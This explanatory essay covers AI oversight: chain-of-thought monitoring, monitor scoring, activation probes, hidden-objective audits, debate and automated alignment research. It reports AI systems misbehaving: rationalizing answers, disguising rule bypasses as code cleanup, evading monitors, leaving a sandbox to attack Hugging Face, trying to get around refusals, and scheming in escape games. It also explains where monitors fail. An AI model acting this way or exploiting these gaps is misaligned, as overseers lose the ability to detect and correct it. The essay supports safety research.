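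When a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, what it writes may still reveal how it reached the answer, but only because it tends to write that way. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) distinguishes computation, where the written reasoning produces the answer, from rationalization, where it justifies an answer reached without it. The terms come from earlier work by Emmons and colleagues. If a model multiplies two long numbers on the page, the written steps produce the answer. If it picks an answer because the user hinted at it, and then writes three sensible paragraphs in support, the paragraphs may have had no influence on the choice. They show a monitor how the answer can be defended, which is often different from how the model reached it.

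Schulz points out that the reasoning does not have to be a complete or accurate record for monitoring to work. It can contain irrelevant remarks and omit harmless shortcuts, as long as the model cannot do the dangerous task without writing something incriminating. Developers therefore need to know what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

Evaluators can test how much a model depends on its chain of thought by giving it the same tasks with its reasoning switched off, but Schulz describes errors in both directions. The model may reason in its answer instead, which makes it look more capable without a chain of thought than it is. The test can also underestimate what a model could do behind a chain of thought that looks empty. Some models do better when they can write meaningless filler, because the extra tokens give the network more room to compute, and a test that allows no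 tokens before the answer removes that room.

### Measuring monitorability

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores a model's written reasoning for legibility (whether a person can read it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). The scores are meant as an early warning. They give a lower bound on how monitorable the model is, because an AI monitor might understand text that people cannot. They do not measure whether the reasoning is the real cause of what the model does, or whether the model planned one thing and did another.

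OpenAI measures instead how well a monitor answers questions about what a model did. It introduced its set of tests in December 2025 and used it in September 2026 on GPT-6 Astra. A model performs a task, a second model reads some of the record and answers a question about it, and OpenAI compares the answer with the truth as established by a separate grader. The tests ask three kinds of question:

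- In intervention tests, the researchers change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use tasks that have few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. The monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- Outcome tests concern something that the grader can check in the result, such as whether a program passes its tests by cheating. The monitor has to detect it.

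The outcome tests are closest to the practical problem of catching misbehaviour. A model could do well on the other tests by accurately reporting what influenced it or how it solved a problem, and still omit evidence of its own misbehaviour.

OpenAI scores monitors with g-mean², which multiplies the share of positive cases a monitor catches by the share of negative cases it lets pass. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it lets no negative cases pass. One that flags cases by coin flip scores 0.25, and one that classifies 90% of each group correctly scores 0.81.

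A more familiar score, F1, would be misleading because it depends on how often the model misbehaves. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 90% of bad runs and 90% of good ones. If half of all runs are bad, F1 is 0.9. If only 1% are bad, F1 falls to about 0.15 because most alarms are now false, even though the model's reasoning is just as revealing. In *CoT monitorability*, the blogger yongzx explains that F1 could therefore make the best-behaved model look the most dangerous. G-mean² is 0.81 in both cases, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. Because it doesn't depend on those rates, it doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise in real use.

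### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra included less incriminating information in its reasoning and had more control over what it wrote there. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment that do not rely on the chain of thought.

The detailed results depend on what the monitor could see. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and showed it the chain of thought alone, the actions alone, or both. It also grouped the results by the length of the reasoning, since longer reasoning usually reveals more.

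| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower score at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions only | Higher score |
| Both | Lower score at most lengths |

Monitors that saw the chain of thought still did much better than those that saw only actions. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to leave out what the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long pieces of reasoning of similar length.

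The comparison at equal length shows how much a given amount of reasoning reveals, but a developer has to monitor whatever reasoning a model writes. OpenAI also compared the two models at medium effort, which is closer to normal use. Astra wrote much less in that comparison and scored lower in almost every test.

Length did not fully explain Astra's lower scores. In two tests, one about destructive actions and the other about health questions in which the patient offers an opinion, Astra scored lower even when it wrote at length. The change OpenAI had introduced shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification, which is rationalization in Schulz's sense. On coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, Astra also tended to describe bypassing the rules as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often said plainly that it was bypassing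 them. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but says it is consistent with more motivated reasoning.

Astra's higher score from actions alone partly reflected franker answers. For example, it told users more often that a hint had influenced it. But not every improvement in the scores was real. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less skilfully. Another difference came mainly from two cases that the monitor had missed. Single results like these are too uncertain to rank two models, although the overall decline appeared across many tests.

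The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well Astra solves competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra solves half of the problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol solves half of those that would take 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. The test also measured mathematical ability, not sabotage. Even so, a more than eightfold increase within one generation suggests that the set of tasks for which models need written reasoning is shrinking quickly.

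AISI also gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning, and Astra followed them in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra wrote in a more compressed style, with more unclear phrases, though people could generally still understand it. AISI had little time and did not test whether Astra would defeat a monitor in practice. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade a monitor when told to, but monitors that also saw its actions usually did much better. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

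The decline in monitorability also complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model and counted 34 cases of serious misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it identified these cases with a monitor that judged the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less than Sol's. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra was less than 47% of its rate for Sol, that could explain the whole difference.

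A drop that large may be unlikely, and other tests did not depend on reading the reasoning. When a safety check refused a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Astra is probably better aligned by these measures, but the count of 34 is less reliable than the count of 73.

OpenAI's findings on later models are similar. In November, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. thezvi, who quotes the passage, adds that monitors with access to the model's actions as well can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

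### Why reasoning reveals less than it did

Pachocki gives three causes, and each weakens one of the conditions that made monitoring work. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the boundary between supervised output and unsupervised reasoning. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and controlling it. Finally, better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

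OpenAI later studied these causes across the stages of training. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) used two indirect measures, a model's ability to reason without writing and its ability to control what it writes. Lower perplexity after pretraining and some changes to the architecture improved reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over what the model writes. The researchers caution that neither measure is the same as monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

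If perplexity is part of the cause, some of the decline in monitorability comes from the same scaling that makes models better. A developer could perfectly follow the rule against supervising reasoning and still find each generation of models harder to monitor. Scaling more slowly would give it more time to respond but would not make a given model any easier to read.

The architectural cause has been the most contentious. In a looped transformer, information passes through some of the layers more than once before the model writes a token. In the earlier example, running all 100 layers twice would allow 200 steps per token, so a problem with 1,000 steps would require four intermediate tokens instead of nine. Korbak and colleagues had warned about such architectures in 2025. When news came out that Astra used looping, several experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra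 than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

OpenAI says that neither looping nor direct pressure on the reasoning caused Astra's decline. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper and then an OpenAI employee, attributed it to a jump in intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes his explanation because the decline is much larger than earlier trends would suggest. By its estimate, a model with Astra's general ability would have a figure of five to nine minutes in AISI's mathematics test, not 30. It also notes that OpenAI found in March that reinforcement learning reduced a model's control over its reasoning, whereas Astra's control increased during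 that stage.

That reversal is hard to explain by intelligence alone. As recently as March, OpenAI had called models' poor control of their reasoning reassuring, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026). But the mathematics figure may be inflated, and one model cannot establish a trend. The November study makes training on model-written text another possible cause, though it does not establish how much each factor affected Astra. If a particular training choice caused much of the decline, OpenAI could reverse it, while a decline caused by intelligence would return with every stronger model.

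### Ten bad runs in a million

A monitor also has to be useful to the people who respond to its alerts. Suppose ten of an AI model's million runs involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good ones has an excellent g-mean² of about 0.90.

If ten of a million runs are bad, a monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will catch nine bad runs and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all will take about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks. At the same rates, a product with ten million runs a day would need about 210 people checking alarms for eight hours a day.

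Reviewers would have to stay attentive through an average of 111 false alarms for every real one. Someone who has correctly dismissed a hundred alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be false, and an agent's records often contain a plausible explanation for what it did. So people could stop well below the 90% of bad runs that the monitor flags. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about one good run in 111,000. Developers can reach that rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then usually miss more bad runs.

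How much extra work a false alarm causes depends on how the developer responds. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the developer has the model try again after each one. In the example, that would take about 0.1% more computation. But trying again does not show whether the model has a dangerous habit, so someone has to investigate to find that out.

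OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several automated layers before human review. Activation probes first look for suspicious patterns inside the network. A reviewing model then reads the reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer flags. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the investigator can reconstruct the order of events from all of an agent's transcripts and run code to check the evidence. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms because the later layers can dismiss them.

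In the example, suppose a second layer dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones. People would then receive about ten false alarms and eight true ones, which they could review in about three hours. However, the system would now miss two of the ten bad runs instead of one, and it would miss more if the second layer tended to dismiss the subtle cases that the first one barely caught.

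NDTV Profit also reports that OpenAI further reviews a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes. A bad run that the probes miss has only a one in twenty chance of being reviewed, so the sample is more useful for measuring how much the probes miss than for catching individual runs. If the probes missed 200 bad runs over a few months, about ten would fall into the sample. If the next layer recognised them, OpenAI would learn that the probes had a serious gap.

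Speed matters too, because a late alarm can't prevent the damage. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, when a model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later. The September case is better evidence, because OpenAI built the system after the July attack on Hugging Face and already knew what that attack looked like. Neither case shows how many incidents the system missed.

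### Monitors that look inside the network

An activation probe does not need the model to write anything. As a network processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers collect these numbers from examples they have labelled, some in which a model was misbehaving and some in which it was not. They then train a small program to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind gives each number *a*ᵢ a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results:

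score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

The constant *b* shifts the total, and the probe raises an alarm when the score is above zero. Training finds the weights that best separate the labelled examples. Probes need little extra computation because the network has already computed the activations, whereas a model that reads transcripts needs much more. If models increasingly reason without writing it down, probes could also detect some of what a chain-of-thought monitor would miss.

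A probe's weakness is that it gives a score without an explanation. If most of the labelled misbehaviour involved stolen passwords, the probe may have learned to react to passwords. It would then flag an administrator's routine work with passwords and miss an agent that deleted evidence. Researchers can test for this by trying the probe on a kind of misbehaviour missing from its training examples, but they can only test kinds they have thought of, so the probe may still fail to generalize to others.

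Probes and written reasoning can check each other. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing whether the words a chain-of-thought monitor treats as important also stand out in the network's internal activity. If a model writes a reassuring explanation while a probe indicates deception, people have reason to investigate, even if they do not know which signal is wrong. Pachocki hopes to combine the two approaches by training monitors with direct access to the network's internals on a much larger scale.

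When Astra was released in early September, OpenAI described activation monitoring as an alternative it was investigating. By the end of October, activation probes were the first layer of its monitoring system. But for some of the most important activity, namely reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models and employees' use of Codex, routine monitoring still starts with a separate model that reads transcripts of what the monitored model writes and does. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity.

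The more ambitious aim of interpretability is to understand what a network is computing, so that researchers can look for a bad objective directly rather than only detect known patterns. Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that interpretability research would need further breakthroughs to produce reliable tools for overseeing models. Hubinger hopes that checking a model's internals will not become harder as models grow, but this depends on those tools.

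### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can test such tools on a model whose fault they already know, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere described such a test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed an automated grader would reward, including things the grader rewarded by mistake. The model also did this in ways the training had not directly reinforced, which suggests that it had learned the general objective.

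Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to the network itself and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, much as a customer could, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used a method that splits the network's activity into components that people can often interpret.

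The result is encouraging for auditors with full access but worrying for those without it. Outsiders often have less access. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in some long computer-security tests. A government that wants independent evidence about a model's objectives may therefore need access to the network and its training data, not only to the finished product.

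A successful search for a planted objective does not show that the same auditors would find one that nobody planted. Marks and colleagues planted the objective using training material about the grader's mistakes, so auditors could find traces of it in the data. An objective that arose as a side effect of training on millions of ordinary tasks might not be described in any document. It might also be less distinct inside the network. For example, it might be a tendency to gather influence that helps with many tasks but appears only in some of them.

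The people who plant an objective choose one they can describe, so they can confirm whether the auditors are right. An auditor of a real model has no such answer to compare with, and may stop too early or mistake a harmless habit for the main problem. The test also covered only one objective in one model. All three well-equipped teams found it, which is some evidence of how hard that objective was to find, but almost none of what share of all possible objectives the teams would find.

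Developers could make the test more informative by planting a wider range of faults through different kinds of training, including faults that arise without training on documents about them. They could also include models with no planted fault, so that auditors have to judge whether there is anything to find. If success rates stayed high, developers would have better grounds to expect success on a new fault. They would still be assuming that faults nobody planted resemble the planted ones closely enough for auditors to find them.

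OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. In many of the simulations, a model misbehaves because OpenAI told it to. This raises the same issue, because a model that misbehaves on instruction may reason differently from one that does so from its own tendencies.

### What silence from a monitor proves

If a monitor finds a passage in which a model plans to steal a password, and records show that the model then stole it, people have definite evidence of misbehavior. If the monitor finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the monitor was to find such a plan if there had been one.

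In the example with a million runs, the monitor catches 90% of bad runs, so a run it doesn't flag has about a one in a million chance of being bad, down from one in 100,000.

But an average catch rate can hide large differences between kinds of misbehaviour. A monitor might catch nearly all misbehaviour that takes an hour of written planning and almost none that the model can carry out in a single step. It may well catch nine of the ten bad runs if they are of various kinds, but it may miss all ten if they come from one habit that leaves no trace in the reasoning. Its owners would then see the same record as if no misbehaviour had happened.

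Korbak and colleagues say that when a model does not have to write out its reasoning, chain-of-thought monitoring does not by itself provide strong evidence of safety. The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence when developers have shown that the model cannot do the harmful task without written reasoning, that this reasoning remains readable, and that the monitor recognises the relevant plans. They have to show this again for each model. AISI's results suggest that a task that takes a person 20 minutes might have required written reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol but not from Astra. Even a monitor that worked equally well on both models would then have no reasoning to read from Astra, so the absence of an alarm on that task would no longer be evidence of safety.

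## Whether weaker judges can check a stronger system

Overseers have to judge whether a model's work is right as well as whether the model is misbehaving, even when they could not have done the work themselves. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes between checking an output and trusting the process behind it, using the example of a string theory textbook. A physicist can evaluate the book by reading it and checking its claims. A reader who knows no physics can only ask about the process, such as who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. If an AI wrote a textbook that no physicist could follow, physicists would be in that reader's position. They would have to rely on the AI's record with easier material, or on evidence from inside the network about what the AI was trying to do.

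Most judgements rely partly on the output itself and partly on beliefs about whoever produced it. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, he could easily invent it, so the alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager who reviews an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs he has hidden on purpose, so her review is good enough only if she has other reasons to think he is not hiding any.

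### Help from AI critics

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise work they could not assess unaided. The simplest is to give the judge an AI assistant. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) had people answer questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than either they or the model did alone, so they must have used some of what it got right without accepting all its mistakes.

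Researchers can test such methods by "sandwiching", which Cotra proposed in 2021. They use a model that is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts who grade the result. For example, people with no medical training might use an AI assistant to judge a model's diagnoses, and doctors would then grade their judgements. The closer these judgements are to the doctors' own, the better the method. But this works only while somebody knows the right answers. If a model surpassed every doctor, researchers would have to assume that a method that helped novices judge doctor-level work would also help doctors judge work beyond their own ability.

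An AI critic reads an answer and points out its flaws. This can make the judge's job much easier, because confirming that a program crashes on a particular input takes one run, while establishing that it never crashes may require understanding all of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but also invented problems. Larger models produce work that is harder to criticise, but they are also better critics. Whether critics can keep helping judges as models get stronger depends on which effect is larger.

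A weaker model can sometimes be a useful critic of a stronger one. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model improved its results by revising its answers in response to a weak model's criticism. Finding one fault can be easier than solving a whole problem or grading the solution. However, the strong model decides what to do with the criticism, so the method relies on that model trying to improve its answers.

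### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides which is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to recognise mistakes that a debater points out, rather than find them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question the AI.

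According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in earlier experiments were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. People who questioned a consultant made many of their mistakes because it obscured the relevant evidence. But in several of the experiments that favoured debate, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, so their quotations may have helped the judge more than their arguments did.

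Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and tasks with images, using weaker AI models as judges. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller in this study. When the debaters had no private information, debate also did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly. The comparison with direct answering matters most in practice, because debate is of little use to a judge who does as well without it.

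Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps. A strong model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers could check the judge's answers because they had automatic tests of the solutions. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the judge's score (an average of F1 for correct and incorrect solutions) was 7 to 16 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. In the other two, it was about the same.

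Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had a critique. Debate helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. This is the more useful improvement for training, because a model rewarded for wrong solutions learns from flawed reasoning. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may provide most of the benefit with fewer steps. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and all the tasks had answers that a computer could check.

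People are harder to study, partly because they start with beliefs of their own. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. By design, about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

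After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people chose the right statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before. Consultancy produced no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate is evidence that people can correct a mistaken belief this way, but their final accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges through weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

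The results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let groups of judges discuss their verdicts. When all the judges in a group were alike, minorities that were right changed their answer more often than minorities that were wrong. The pattern reversed in groups of different judges. Adding copies of the same model may therefore do little to correct its mistakes.

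A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people who explained their verdicts in writing sided with a debater who had used a biased argument in 121 of 196 cases (62%). Judges seemed to do better when they relied on physical or other concrete evidence, although the sample was small. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having the two AIs work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. If both cooperating AIs share a mistake or want to mislead the judge, they may settle on a false answer that nobody challenges.

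Debate may be more useful in training than as a one-time check. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate training with ordinary reinforcement learning in which an AI grades the answers. Carro and colleagues call the result the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking. They also cite an experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Researchers have sketched a safety case built on debate, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented example of a leading laboratory using such oversight methods in production.

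### Training a strong model on a weak one's answers

Judges might not need to be right every time if the stronger model learns what they meant rather than copying their mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this possibility in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalization. They trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, which stood in for human supervisors, and found that the students could outperform their teachers. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

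PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's own score, "result" is the strong model's score after training on the teacher's answers, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60, the strong model scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the strong model has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5.

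A student model can surpass its teacher because pretraining has already taught it much of what it needs, and the teacher's answers mainly show it which task to perform. Random mistakes in those answers contain no pattern for the student to learn, but it may learn systematic ones. For example, if the teacher always prefers the more confident answer, the student may learn to sound confident. Human supervisors make many systematic mistakes.

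PGR has the same limitation as sandwiching, because calculating it requires knowing the ceiling, and that requires correct answers. Carlsmith suggests gathering evidence from easier problems that people can grade. If they can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. Good results would give them some reason to trust it at difficulty 3. He adds that this fails if the model is scheming, since it could answer honestly wherever people can grade its answers and mislead them elsewhere.

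### How oversight holds up as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system pulls ahead. They treated oversight as a contest between a Guard and a usually more capable opponent, which they called Houdini. Each model received one Elo rating for its play as Guard and another for its play as Houdini. If those ratings are *G* and *H*, the Guard wins with probability

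*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. The researchers then compared models' skill at each game with their general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They fitted lines to this comparison and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseer is 400 points behind in general ability. Their estimates allow for oversight in several steps, using models of intermediate ability.

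| Game | What the stronger player tries to do | Successful oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Pass as a villager while eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade the judge of its side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malfunction in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The 51.7% success rate in Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, so the judge contributed almost nothing. Success rates in the other games were far lower, but random play almost never wins those games. Success generally declined further as the capability gap grew.

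How much each side gained from greater ability depended on the game. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly more successful at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers much more than the inspectors. Stronger models were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they were no better at hiding them. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and benefits more from each gain in ability.

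These figures are not estimates of how often a real AI would escape, because the researchers told the models to be deceptive, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and acting out an escape in a story is quite different from escaping. The trends are more informative than the percentages, and they suggest that overseers cannot count on keeping up just by becoming more capable too.

### The argument by induction

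If oversight works better across small gaps in capability, people might not have to judge a superintelligent system directly. A model they trust could help them align a slightly stronger one, which would help with the next, and so on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes recursive reward modelling, an early version of this idea that Leike and others proposed in 2018. In this method, models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and increasingly capable models help train increasingly powerful systems.

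Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the plan as a series of agents numbered from 0. Its logic resembles a proof by induction, in which a mathematician shows that a statement holds for the first number, and that if it holds for any number it also holds for the next. The corresponding claims about AI are:

- Base case: people can establish that Agent 0 is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective.
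- Step: if Agent *N* is not scheming, people working with it can align Agent *N* + 1 and judge correctly whether they have succeeded.

The base case has reasonable but incomplete support. Hubinger argues that misaligned models have so far been fairly easy to catch, and AI developers can choose an Agent 0 whose reasoning they can still read. But a less capable Agent 0 is further from the system they eventually want to build, while a model like Astra would be closer but harder to check. For the inductive step, Agent *N* must have no hidden objectives and be good enough at research to help. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people must also be able to assess the work that Agent *N* + 1 will do on its own successor.

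*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests the step most directly. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. (The two scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability.) Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

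The result is notable because a weaker model did much of what Anthropic's own alignment training does, at least by that measure. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the researchers had chosen the ten kinds of failure to fix. The same audit guided Sonnet's search and produced the final score, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiment is therefore evidence that a weaker model can improve a stronger one's behaviour on tests people have already designed, but it is much weaker evidence that people would know whether the stronger model was aligned.

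### Ten hand-overs

Unlike the step in a proof by induction, a hand-over from one model to the next can fail. If each hand-over has a 95% chance of success, failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a 95% chance of completing all ten, each would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Engels and colleagues suggest describing such a process by its half-life, the number of hand-overs after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to one half. At 95% reliability, the half-life is about 13.5 hand-overs.

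The hand-overs are unlikely to be independent. If they all use the same training method, and that method has a 95% chance of working for every model in the series, the whole series also has a 95% chance of success. But the method may work only up to some level of ability, and successes below that level would give people false confidence. The 95% may also be too high for later hand-overs, where people understand less of the work. If reliability starts at 95% and drops by one percentage point with each hand-over, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 37%.

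The assumption that nobody repairs a failure is too pessimistic for failures that people can see. If people catch and fix half of all failures before the next hand-over, the chance of success after ten hand-overs rises from 60% to about 78%. If they fix four out of five, it rises to about 90%. Hidden failures could persist, because a misaligned model could align its successor to itself, as Hubinger fears. Developers would be in a better position if they kept several independent checks, including some that do not involve the latest model, and kept an earlier model they could return to.

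Taking smaller steps makes each hand-over easier but adds chances to fail. Engels and colleagues calculated that intermediate steps help when a Guard has the advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. When the opponent has that advantage, their calculations show that extra steps make success less likely, and even a single step will probably fail.

### Automated alignment research

AI systems that help to align their successors are doing alignment research, so the induction argument depends on how well they do it. In 2022 Leike proposed building an "alignment MVP", or minimum viable product. Carlsmith uses the term for AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks building this is easier than aligning a superintelligence directly and would help a great deal with the rest of the problem. Human researchers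 are slow and scarce, and they may run out of time if AI speeds up the development of more capable AI but not the work on safety.

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it, and alignment includes all three. The first aims to improve a number, such as a model's rate of deception. The second, normal science, requires judgements about what an experiment means, but further experiments can correct those judgements. In the third, conceptual research, people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, as in philosophy, and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker.

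AI agents are already good at the first kind. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to work out how to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. According to Anthropic, two of its researchers had spent seven days on the problem and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60 and the ceiling were 90, those results would correspond to scores of about 67 and 89. Both models in the experiment were small, and the agents could always use a score to check whether an idea had worked.

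Chen and colleagues gave agents based on Opus 4.8 a wider range of problems. For each of ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, five agents worked in parallel to improve a small model. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and saw how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score they had closed. They continued until they stopped making progress or reached 48 hours. The score combined three to five tests so that an agent could not do well by improving only one.

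The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, in most of the automated audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents were allowed to optimize for a single test, the improvement did not generalize. The method's success therefore depended partly on people choosing a good variety of tests.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The human researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts and was probably due in part to luck. Giving agents a human idea to start from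 did not improve their results. The study shows that agents can quickly search through many possible repairs once people have defined what counts as a repair.

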